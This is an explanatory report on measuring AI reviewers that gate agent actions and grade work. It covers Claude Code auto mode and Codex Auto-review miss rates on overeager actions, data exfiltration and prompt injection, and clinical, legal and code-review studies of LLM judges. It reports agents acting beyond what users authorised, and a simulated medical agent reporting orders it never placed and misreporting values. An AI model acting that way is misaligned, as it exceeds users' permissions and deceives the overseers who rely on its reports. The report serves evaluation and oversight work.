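Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. In its auto mode, a reviewer model decides, in place of the user, whether to allow risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. It also wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

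The reviewer missed nine of the 52 cases (17%), which is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of an approval is about 6 on the published figures, but could be from about 3 to 11. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only 52 cases, so testing another million harmless actions would hardly reduce it.

As is usual with past faults, the 52 cases include only overeager actions that someone noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also used these cases to tune part of the reviewer and to help decide what information it should see. The rate on new cases could therefore be higher than 17%.

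The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders only what the filter blocked. In the published results, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The second stage can only turn blocks into approvals, so it reduced the false rejections and increased the misses. On these figures, an approval by the filter alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 14, more than twice that of the full system. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because auto mode is meant to interrupt people rarely, and it warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

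The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation. The margin of error is much narrower here, about 4% to 7%, but the test covers one type of danger and provides little evidence about overeager actions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate. The two results are compatible because each miss rate describes the reviewer's performance on a particular set of cases. The miss rate in actual use depends on how often ambiguous cases occur. A test set should therefore include a known proportion of ambiguous cases, and their miss rate should be reported separately.

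These rates have since become relevant to many more people, because by November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. However, the March figures are for a reviewer that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rates would need to be measured again for a different model.

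OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review, which decides whether the agent may act outside a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic cases for the safety tests because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The table restates both companies' results as error rates.

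| Reviewer | Test cases | Number | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | |
| Auto mode | Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Auto-review | Real actions that users had approved | Not given | | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% | |

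In prompt injection, text that the agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. The table doesn't show that Auto-review is better at stopping overeager actions, since OpenAI's cases are synthetic and Anthropic's are real. Readers also can't calculate a margin of error for OpenAI's rates without the number of cases.

The result also depends a good deal on what counts as a fault. The 0.7% covers three kinds of injection attack. When Trębacz and colleagues include other kinds, such as deleting or tampering with data, the rate rises to 9.8%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, many of these actions are not faults that matter for release, and expert severity labels would have separated them out.

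OpenAI also reports an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions. Most of those actions stayed inside the restricted area, so Auto-review never examined them. The figure measures how rarely the system interrupts people, not how well it reviews.

### Estimating the true share of faulty work

Once a team knows its reviewer's error rates, it can use the verdicts to estimate how much of the incoming work is faulty. The reviewer flags, or rejects, a share s of the work. This share includes the faulty work it catches and the sound work it wrongly rejects:

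s = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)r

Here b is again the base rate, f the false approval rate and r the false rejection rate. Solving for b gives

b = (s − r) / (1 − f − r)

If a reviewer rejects 20% of all items, and it approves 20% of faulty items (its false approval rate) and rejects 10% of sound ones (its false rejection rate), then the true share of faulty items is (0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 14.3%. Of 1,000 items, about 143 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 114 of these and approves 29, and it wrongly rejects 86 sound items. Of its 800 approvals, 3.6% are faulty.

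Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the error rates themselves. In this report's symbols, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[s(1 − s)/N + b²f(1 − f)/F + (1 − b)²r(1 − r)/S] / (1 − f − r)²

where N is the number of verdicts, F the number of labelled faulty items and S the number of labelled sound ones. With 1,000 verdicts and 50 labelled items of each kind, the estimate of 14.3% has a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate, because most of the work is sound. With 500 labelled sound items instead of 50, the margin falls to about 5 points.

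A team therefore needs many labelled faulty items to bound the false approval rate, but many labelled sound ones to estimate the share of faulty work. The paper suggests starting with about ten labelled items of each kind and using the first estimates to decide how to divide the rest.

The correction becomes unstable as 1 − f − r approaches zero, where the reviewer does no better than chance. A negative estimate means that the reviewer flagged a smaller share of the work than its assumed false rejection rate, either because of sampling error or because that rate is outdated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing 1 − f − r with its margin of error. It also recommends justifying any use of one labelled set for several author models, because the reviewer's error rates may differ between models.

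### Testing whether the fault share is below a limit

An estimate doesn't settle whether a model or other author is good enough. Feng and colleagues developed a test to decide this. It starts by assuming that the share of faulty work is at or above the limit, and certifies the author only if there is strong evidence against that assumption.

Suppose the limit is 10%. Experts label 500 randomly chosen items and find 25 faulty. The reviewer approves 5 of these and rejects about 10% of the sound ones, then judges 10,000 further items. The test runs as follows:

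1. Choose the limit, a = 10%, and the acceptable risk of certifying an author who is not below it, here 5%.
2. Estimate the reviewer's error rates from the labelled items: f = 20% and r = 10%.
3. Work out what share the reviewer would flag if exactly 10% of the work were faulty: a′ = r + (1 − f − r)a = 17%.
4. Subtract a margin for chance, 1.645 × √[a′(1 − a′)/N + a²f(1 − f)/F + (1 − a)²r(1 − r)/S]. This comes to 2.5 percentage points.
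5. Certify the author only if the reviewer flags less than 14.5% of the 10,000 items.

If 5% of the work is faulty, the reviewer will flag about 13.5%, and the author will probably pass. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the margin would be only 0.6 points. Not knowing them exactly reduces statistical power. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap", and more expert labels reduce it.

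Using the 10,000 AI verdicts can still be worse than ignoring them. A flag rate of 14.5% corresponds to a fault share of about 6.4%, so the author passes only if the estimated fault share is below that. A conventional test using only the 500 expert labels would pass any author with a fault share below about 7.8% in that sample, so the team would do better to ignore this reviewer's verdicts. With a reviewer that misses 10% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of sound work, the cut-off would be about 8.5%, and the verdicts would help. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when AI verdicts help.

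In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept the rate of wrong certifications at about the intended 5%. It outperformed expert labels alone only when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference usually had more statistical power than the test. This existing method uses expert labels to correct the judge's average without modelling the judge's two error rates.

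The test assumes that the expert labels are correct and that both sets of items come from the same stream of work. The proof also relies on an approximation that improves with sample size, so the 5% is only approximate with 25 faulty items. A team that compares several reviewers needs separate data to choose between them, because picking the best one on the test's own labels makes a wrong certification more likely.

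### Putting bounds on the reviewer's errors

With few expert labels, the estimated error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by ruling out implausible rates.

Their method looks for the combination of fault share, false approval rate and false rejection rate that makes all the observed counts most likely, in both the labelled set and the larger set that has only verdicts. It allows each error rate to vary only within a range that the labelled items support. By default, the rate has a 75% probability of lying inside this range, given the labels and no prior preference for any value. If the reviewer caught 20 of 25 faults, the method keeps its catch rate between about 69% and 87%. More labels narrow the range.

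The method makes estimates vary less from sample to sample but introduces some bias. If the true rate lies outside the range, the estimate will be consistently too high or too low. In a simplified version with fixed rates instead of ranges, collecting more data reduces the benefit but not the bias. The false rejection rate matters most when faults are rare. If 5% of work is faulty, a small error in that rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the false approval rate.

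On real data, the method reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, by up to about 9%. A version that first groups items by the reviewer's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where labels were scarce. After taking square roots, these are reductions in the typical error of up to about 5% and 16%. The theory also doesn't cover ranges estimated from the same labels the method then reuses. The method seems well suited to tracking the fault share over time with few labels, and less suited to proving that the share is below a limit.

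### Letting the reviewer abstain

A reviewer that may decline to answer can be more reliable on the cases it decides. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets a minimum confidence for a judge so that its accepted verdicts meet an error target.

One method accepts an AI judge's verdict only if its uncertainty score, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false", is within a cut-off. To set the cut-off, researchers run the judge on a labelled set. For each possible cut-off, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate a 95% upper bound on the error rate. With no errors, this is approximately the same 3/n bound, so a 5% target requires at least 59 accepted verdicts. They choose the cut-off that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound within the target. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the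 web and tries again with a second cut-off. It abstains if it is still too uncertain.

Badshah and colleagues tested this on four sets of 2,000 factual questions. The error rate stayed within the target for every combination of judge, answering model and question set, but often because the judge reached a verdict on very few answers. The table shows the share of answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on which one judge, Qwen3-14B, reached a verdict.

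| Question set | 5% error target | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

New evidence helped the judge far more than rechecking its own verdict. With Qwen3-8B as the judge on HotpotQA and a 20% target, rechecking raised the share of cases it decided from 5% to 7%, while web search raised it to 74%.

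The guarantee is weaker than it appears because the 95% bound holds for a cut-off fixed in advance, while the method tries many and keeps the most generous one that passes. When Badshah and colleagues correct for this search, the Qwen3-8B judge's coverage at a 10% target falls from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. They consider this correction far too strict and use the uncorrected version for their main results. A team could avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off on half of its labels and calculating the bound on the other half.

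The target also counts wrong rejections, not just wrong approvals. A reviewer that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases meets a 5% target. But if it approved only 200 items and all 50 errors were approvals, a quarter of the approved work would be faulty. For a release gate, the team should measure only the share of approved items that are faulty.

The method assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones, so it needs a new calibration whenever the task, author model or judge changes. Changes in search results mattered less. When the searches were repeated three months later, most of the pages returned were different, but the error rates stayed within their targets.

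### Repeated runs and null tests

An AI reviewer may give different verdicts on the same item, so it makes sense to run each test item several times, but this doesn't replace collecting more faults. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly one judge's errors correlate between repeated runs, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On a set of difficult comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for models of the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a majority vote of five runs raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

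A standard formula for the approximate number of independent faults to which repeated runs are equivalent is nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the number of faults, k is the number of runs on each, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same fault. Five runs on each of 60 faults give 300 verdicts, but at a correlation of 0.95 they provide only about as much evidence as 63 independent faults. Applying the 3/n rule to all 300 verdicts would therefore give a rate of "under 1%" when the evidence supports only "under 5%".

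Repeated runs are still useful for finding faults that the reviewer catches only some of the time. If authors can resubmit unchanged work, a fault with a one-in-five chance of approval has a 67% chance of being approved at least once in five attempts. The team should then measure how often a fault is approved in any of the permitted attempts, or stop authors from resubmitting unchanged work.

A null test gives the reviewer a case with nothing to find. Usami and colleagues showed judges two identical answers, asked which was better, and called any preference "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In their main study, two judges each saw 102 such pairs under two sets of instructions and never expressed a preference.

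Passing this test did not make the judges useful. Under strict instructions, one of them chose the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, often calling a tie instead. A judge that always answers "tie" would pass every null test. Unusual inputs can also change the result. Llama 3.1 8B picked no winner in 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but it picked one in all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers.

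For a release gate, a similar test would submit the same work twice, changing only the author's name or the wording of the title. If the verdicts differed by more than the ordinary variation between runs, something other than the work would be affecting the result. Matching verdicts would prove little, since a reviewer that approves everything would also produce them.

### After a change of model or prompt

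A newer or larger model is not always a better reviewer. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed an improvement too large to put down to chance, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on one set but went from 78% to 77% on another. These are not today's strongest models, and the tests may have missed small improvements. Still, the results give no reason to assume that an error rate measured on one model will hold after an upgrade.

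The most efficient way to compare an old and a new reviewer is to run both on the same faults and look at where they differ. Suppose that of 300 faults, both catch 260, both miss 20, the old reviewer alone catches 12, and the new one alone catches 8. The old reviewer's miss rate is 9.3% and the new one's is 10.7%, but a split of 12 to 8 could easily be chance. The team should still read the 12 faults that only the new reviewer misses. If several are severe, it has a good reason to delay the switch.

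The comparison depends on good records. In one of their own experiments, Yang, Hou and Yang had judges debate each other, and accuracy sometimes rose by more than 30 percentage points. But their program counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for option A, and it didn't save the original answers or record which ones it had failed to read, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. A team should therefore save the model version, the prompt, the full answer, whether the program could read it, and what the gate did if the program couldn't.

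A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Usami and colleagues could confirm the name that an online service reported, but not that the model behind it had stayed the same. Testing the reviewer on the same small set of faults every week would help detect such a change, although 60 faults will reveal only a large one. The team should keep other faults out of this weekly test and all prompt tuning, so that it has fresh cases when it needs to measure the reviewer again.

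## Evidence from law, medicine and other expert work

Lawyers and doctors already judge work in which a mistake can lose someone a case or harm their health, so researchers can compare an AI reviewer's verdicts with theirs. But experts also disagree with each other. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average. An AI reviewer's disagreement with one expert is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a second expert would disagree with the first.

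### Answers about fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. One person asked whether enclosed corridors and toilets count towards the floor area that determines how many people a sports facility may hold. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the questions and then graded its own answers. For each grade, it received the question, its answer and the agency's official answer, and had to reply with 1 if its answer was correct and complete enough, and 0 otherwise.

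Two of the researchers graded the answers separately. They were not legal experts, but they had the official answer and the relevant laws to refer to. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows each outcome as a share of all answers.

| | People judge it right | People judge it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
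| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

These shares give all the quantities that a release decision needs:

- False approval rate: 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2%
- False rejection rate: 10.8 / 72.0 = 15%
- Likelihood ratio of an approval: 0.85 / 0.032 ≈ 26
- Wrong answers among those accepted: 0.9 / 62.1 = 1.4%, compared with 28% before review

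Chae and colleagues report percentages, not counts. If they graded an answer to each of the 876 questions in their set, GPT-4o accepted about 8 of 245 wrong answers. The actual rate of false approvals could then be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.3%.

The official answer led to errors in both directions. GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that gave more detail than the agency's short reply. The wrong answers it accepted were often vague and left out a necessary detail, such as which ministry was responsible.

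A release gate can rarely use this set-up, because an organisation that already had the official answer to a new question would send that answer instead. The 3.2% is a good guide to how well such a judge can test a model on old questions, but not to how well it would vet answers to new ones.

### A legal judgment graded by GPT-4o

GPT-4o was also given the correct solution in a Polish study, but did far worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a case. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and no fundamental errors.

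The official examining committee graded the three judgments. GPT-4o then graded them using criteria from the committee's own documents and the correct legal analysis.

| Author | Total from the committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
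| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The committee gave all three judgments failing marks, while GPT-4o would have passed them all. A higher pass mark would not have fixed this, because GPT-4o's scores for the best and worst judgments were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee, and GPT-4o gave its top score to a judgment that the committee ranked second.

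The committee found that the texts cited provisions that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. Its members admitted that the texts, especially GPT-4.1's, had at first looked legally valid to them too, and that they saw the flaws only on closer reading. GPT-4o's comments, by contrast, were mostly superficial.

Three judgments on one case are too few to estimate a false approval rate. A reviewer that approves only 37% of faulty work would approve three out of three about 5% of the time. The committee also gave a single set of marks, so we don't know how closely its members agreed. In Karp and colleagues' account, the committee contradicted itself by faulting Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. Still, gaps of 51 to 77 points are much larger than ordinary disagreement between graders.

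GPT-4o was much better at narrow questions about similar cases. On 101 appeals, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body, with an average accuracy of 97.7%. That figure somewhat overstates its ability, because some of these questions nearly always have the same answer. For example, only 4% of the appeals were late.

### Replacing a human grader in German law

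The AI judges that Nagl and colleagues tested are about two years newer than GPT-4o, and they came much closer to human graders. The study used 15 exam cases with three solutions each: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three legal experts from a pool of five graded each solution blind. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 24 points out of 100 on average. Six AI judges graded the same solutions against a reference solution.

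The researchers tested whether an AI judge could replace a human grader by comparing it with each of the five graders in turn. For every solution a grader had marked, they checked whether that grader's mark or the judge's was closer to the other graders' marks. The judge wins against a grader if there is good statistical evidence that the share of solutions on which it comes closer is less than 15 percentage points below the grader's share. It passes if its winning rate, the share of graders it wins against, is at least 0.5.

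GPT-5.4-mini, the study's main judge, had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.00 on model-written ones. In other words, it won against three of the five graders in the first case and none in the second. This looks like strong evidence that AI judges fail on the work of other models, but there are several reasons to be cautious:

- Half of the 30 "human-written" solutions came from people who had used AI.
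- With only five graders, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95.
- Each grader had marked 14 to 21 human-written solutions but only 7 to 11 model-written ones, which makes a win much harder to establish.

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the third point matters. Its winning rate also fell, from 0.60 to 0.20, because there were fewer solutions to test it on. But averaged over the five graders, it matched or beat the person in 54% of comparisons on human-written solutions and 64% on model-written ones. By the same measure, GPT-5.4-mini did worse on model-written solutions, falling from 62% to 41%.

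The evidence that judges are too generous to model-written work is more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 7 points higher than the human graders did, and model-written ones 18 points higher. By this measure, five of the six judges were more generous to the model-written solutions, the exception being GPT-5.4-mini. Since the pass mark is 50, an extra 18 points can turn a clear fail into a pass. Gemini passed 74% of solutions by 12 models, but would have passed 46% after subtracting its measured generosity.

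If a judge marks model-written work too high, a team can correct for this by raising the pass mark, as long as it has measured how much too high the marks are. Raising the pass mark won't remove errors that go in both directions. GPT-5.4-mini's marks for model-written solutions were almost exactly right on average, but a typical mark was still 13 points off. Its agreement with the human graders on whether a solution passed was lower for model-written work (a kappa of 0.40) than for human-written work (0.60).

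### Answers to surgical patients

The most useful medical result for a release gate comes from the Mayo Clinic, because an LLM judge reviewed real answers there without a reference answer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two doctors classified each exchange separately and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third doctor if necessary.

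The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025. The judge received the question, the answer, details of the operation and approved medical guidance. Following the same steps as the doctors, it decided first whether the assistant should answer such a question at all, then whether the assistant had responded properly. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 132 invented questions and left them unchanged for the real ones.

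| | Doctors judge it right | Doctors judge it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| Judge rejects | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

The reviewer approved 35 of 357 wrong answers (9.8%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points) and rejected 50 of 928 correct ones (5.4%). It was therefore about 10 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. Wrong answers made up 28% of all answers but 3.8% of those it approved.

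On fire-safety law, this judge agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.84 versus about 0.74), but it approved wrong answers at three times GPT-4o's rate.

Collaco and colleagues don't separate the 35 wrong approvals by how dangerous they were. A wrong approval could involve anything from a missing emergency warning to an unnecessary one, so the 35 could be mostly harmless or include several serious errors. The researchers did examine the reasons for all 50 wrong rejections, and in half of them the judge rejected the answer as not specific enough. The same analysis of the wrong approvals would have been more useful for a release decision.

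### Serious errors in letters to cancer patients

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), a study at a German university hospital, does report serious errors separately. It tested how well six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found errors in letters to cancer patients. Medical experts had already marked the errors, and their agreement with each other was almost perfect by the usual standards.

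The best combination of model and prompt missed 10% of the major and critical errors (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), and the worst missed 87%. Pakull and colleagues chose the best combination by its results on these same letters, so its miss rate on other letters is probably somewhat higher than 10%.

Overall agreement with the experts would have been a poor way to choose between these judges. The combination that missed the fewest serious errors had the lowest agreement, 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa, because it raised many false alarms. Half of the combinations scored about 0.84 or more. A judge can score that well and still miss most of the serious errors, presumably because most sections of a letter contain none.

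More reasoning didn't help here either. With the same detailed instructions, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers caught 62% of the serious errors, while the version that answers directly caught 90%. The reasoning version also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests its threshold for reporting an error was higher.

Many favourable results in medicine concern only overall agreement. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, graded summaries of patient records on nine qualities. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.818, and its median score matched theirs. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a doctor. We can't tell from these figures how many dangerous errors it would have approved.

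### What a medical text leaves out

A medical text can be dangerous because it leaves something out, such as an allergy or a warning sign. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight AI judge designs on clinical notes with known errors, each paired with an intact copy. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting omissions.

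The best design did somewhat better on critical omissions, scoring 0.68, which is still weak. It was close to guessing when a note had stated a fact twice and part of one statement remained. Someone reading the note quickly might miss this too.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing whether AI judges could pick out answers to patients that clinicians considered incomplete. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.66 on the same kind of scale. With a threshold set to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review most of the data. The judges often objected to gaps that clinicians considered unimportant and overlooked the ones that mattered.

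Approval of a medical note is much better evidence that the note's contents are correct than that the note is complete. A team could reduce this problem by giving the reviewer a list of what each kind of note must contain, so it can check for each item instead of having to notice what is missing.

### Whether a medical agent acted safely

AI judges also decide whether a model's actions are safe. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested such judges in a simulated patient-record system, with tasks including looking up laboratory results and ordering medication. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight models from 2025 then judged the runs.

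Comparing each faulty run with its correct original shows whether a judge noticed the fault or just rejects a lot of work. The table gives the difference in rejection rates between the two, in percentage points, for judges told to check each step. Some faults don't change the agent's final answer, so the table lists them separately.

| What the judges saw | Difference if the answer is unchanged | Difference if the answer changes | Correct runs rejected |
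|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer rejected about half of the work, whether or not it was faulty. Showing them the record system's replies reduced false rejections the most and let them check reported values against the real ones. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help, and made the judges worse at catching misreported values.

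With all this material, the judges missed 16% of the faults on average. They missed only 1% of mixed-up units and 2% of wrong patients. But they missed 20% of reports of orders the agent had never placed, and 51% of misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations judges gave when they wrongly called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had noticed that the value contradicted the record but approved the run anyway.

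A model's overall miss rate was a poor guide to how well it caught the most dangerous faults. The smaller of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B, had the worst overall miss rate, 29%, but caught all 12 faults in the highest category of harm. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, missed 22% overall but failed to catch 4 of those 12, all tenfold overdoses. Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, caught all four.

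With only twelve faults, a judge that catches them all could still have a true miss rate of up to 22%. Ghafouri also assigned the harm categories by rule, without review by clinicians. Even so, a hospital that picked MedGemma for its medical training, or because its overall miss rate was lower than gpt-oss-20B's, would have chosen badly on this evidence.

Ordinary software caught some faults that the judges missed. A program that checks fixed rules, such as whether a required laboratory test came before an order, caught 71% of the faults. A majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. However, Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so it could not reject any of them. In a real hospital, the program would sometimes reject sound work, so combining it with the judges would produce more false rejections than the study suggests.

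### What separates the better results from the worse

The table lists the studies that report a false approval rate or a close equivalent. The rates cover different kinds of fault, so small differences between them mean little.

| Study | Reviewer and year of the model | What it had besides the work | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Official answer | 3.2% | 15% |
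| Karp and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Criteria and correct analysis | 3 of 3 | No sound work to reject |
| Collaco and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Approved medical guidance | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Pakull and colleagues, best result | Qwen3-235B, 2025 | Definition of an error | 10% of serious errors | High |
| Ghafouri, average | Six open-weight models, 2025 | Replies from the record system | 16% | 6.5% |

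A reference answer helps, but it isn't enough. GPT-4o had the correct solution in both legal studies, yet the results differed sharply. In the fire-safety law study, it only had to decide whether an answer matched a short official one. In the Polish exam study, it had to rate eight qualities of a long judgment, and a judgment can resemble the reference but still apply the wrong law. The studies also differ in language and subject, so the form of the task may not fully explain the difference in results.

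A newer judge had a similar weakness with references. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open-ended exam answers against reference answers. Its agreement with six medical experts, measured by kappa, was 0.65. The experts focused on medically or linguistically important errors, while the AI judges relied more on overlap with the reference's wording and often missed errors the reference did not cover.

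When work has no reference answer, evidence about the case seems to be the best substitute. Ghafouri's experiment supports this most convincingly because the judges and the faults stayed the same and only the material given to the judges changed. An AI reviewer checking medical answers should therefore have the patient's record and the current guidance, and one checking legal answers should have the text of the law.

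Narrow criteria also help, although AI judges handle some much better than others. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Collaco and colleagues compared five AI judges, including GPT-5 from 2025, with clinicians on 11 criteria for answers to health workers. The best judge matched the clinicians on only four. A team that finds a similar pattern could let the AI reviewer decide the criteria on which it matches human experts and leave the others to people.

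Longer definitions don't always make a criterion easier to apply. When Pakull and colleagues added detailed rules to the prompt, four of the six models caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the serious errors, but MedGemma caught 10 points fewer. When the models scored summaries for qualities such as thoroughness, detailed rules moved every model's scores further from the experts' scores. Example judgments worked better for most models on that task.

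In the same study, all six judges favoured model-written text more than the experts did, including text from models other than their own. Experts preferred human-written discharge summaries in 85% of comparisons and model-written ones in 7%. The judge that agreed best with the experts, gpt-oss-120b, chose the human-written summary in 66% and the model-written one in 34%. Together with the generous marks in the German law study, this is a good reason to test a reviewer on faults in model-written work if it will be approving such work.

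### Results that newer models may have overtaken

The Polish exam result is the most likely to be out of date, because it comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The main judge in the 2026 German law study was within half a point of the human graders on average. That study used a different exam, so it doesn't prove that a current model would have failed the three Polish judgments, but leniency of 50 points or more no longer seems typical. The fire-safety figures also come from GPT-4o, and a newer model might well reject fewer correct answers for being too detailed.

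The Mayo Clinic judge was a small model from 2025, so a stronger one may miss fewer wrong answers. The open-weight models in the two hospital studies are also from 2025. Pakull and colleagues chose open-weight models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. A hospital in that position depends on improvements in open-weight models and may not benefit from progress in the strongest commercial ones.

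The German law results and DeepSeek's kappa of 0.65 come from 2026 models, so they are harder to dismiss as old, although stronger models have appeared since. Human disagreement also limits how well any judge can score on such tasks, because no set of marks can agree closely with all three graders when they are 24 points apart.

Ghafouri found that a judge that sees only the final answer can't detect a skipped laboratory check that leaves the answer unchanged, and this will hold for any future model.

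## When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said their organisation relies on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has an interest in the results, sponsored the survey. Only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production, so most of these organisations have little way of knowing what such reviews miss.

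The value of an agent's approval of its own work depends on its false approval rate for its own faults. A rate measured on other authors' faults can be far too low, because authors fix the faults they notice and submit the rest. Suppose a model writes code with 500 faults and repairs 400 of them when it checks its draft, leaving 100 for the reviewer. If the reviewer is the same model, it may overlook many of these for the same reason it did the first time.

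### The chance that both miss a fault

Write f₁ for the share of faults that the author's own check misses, f₂ for the share that the reviewer would miss, and ρ for the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). The share of faults that both miss is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the share that both would miss if their errors were independent. The second is the excess due to correlation, and it follows from the definition of correlation. The formula also applies to two reviewers.

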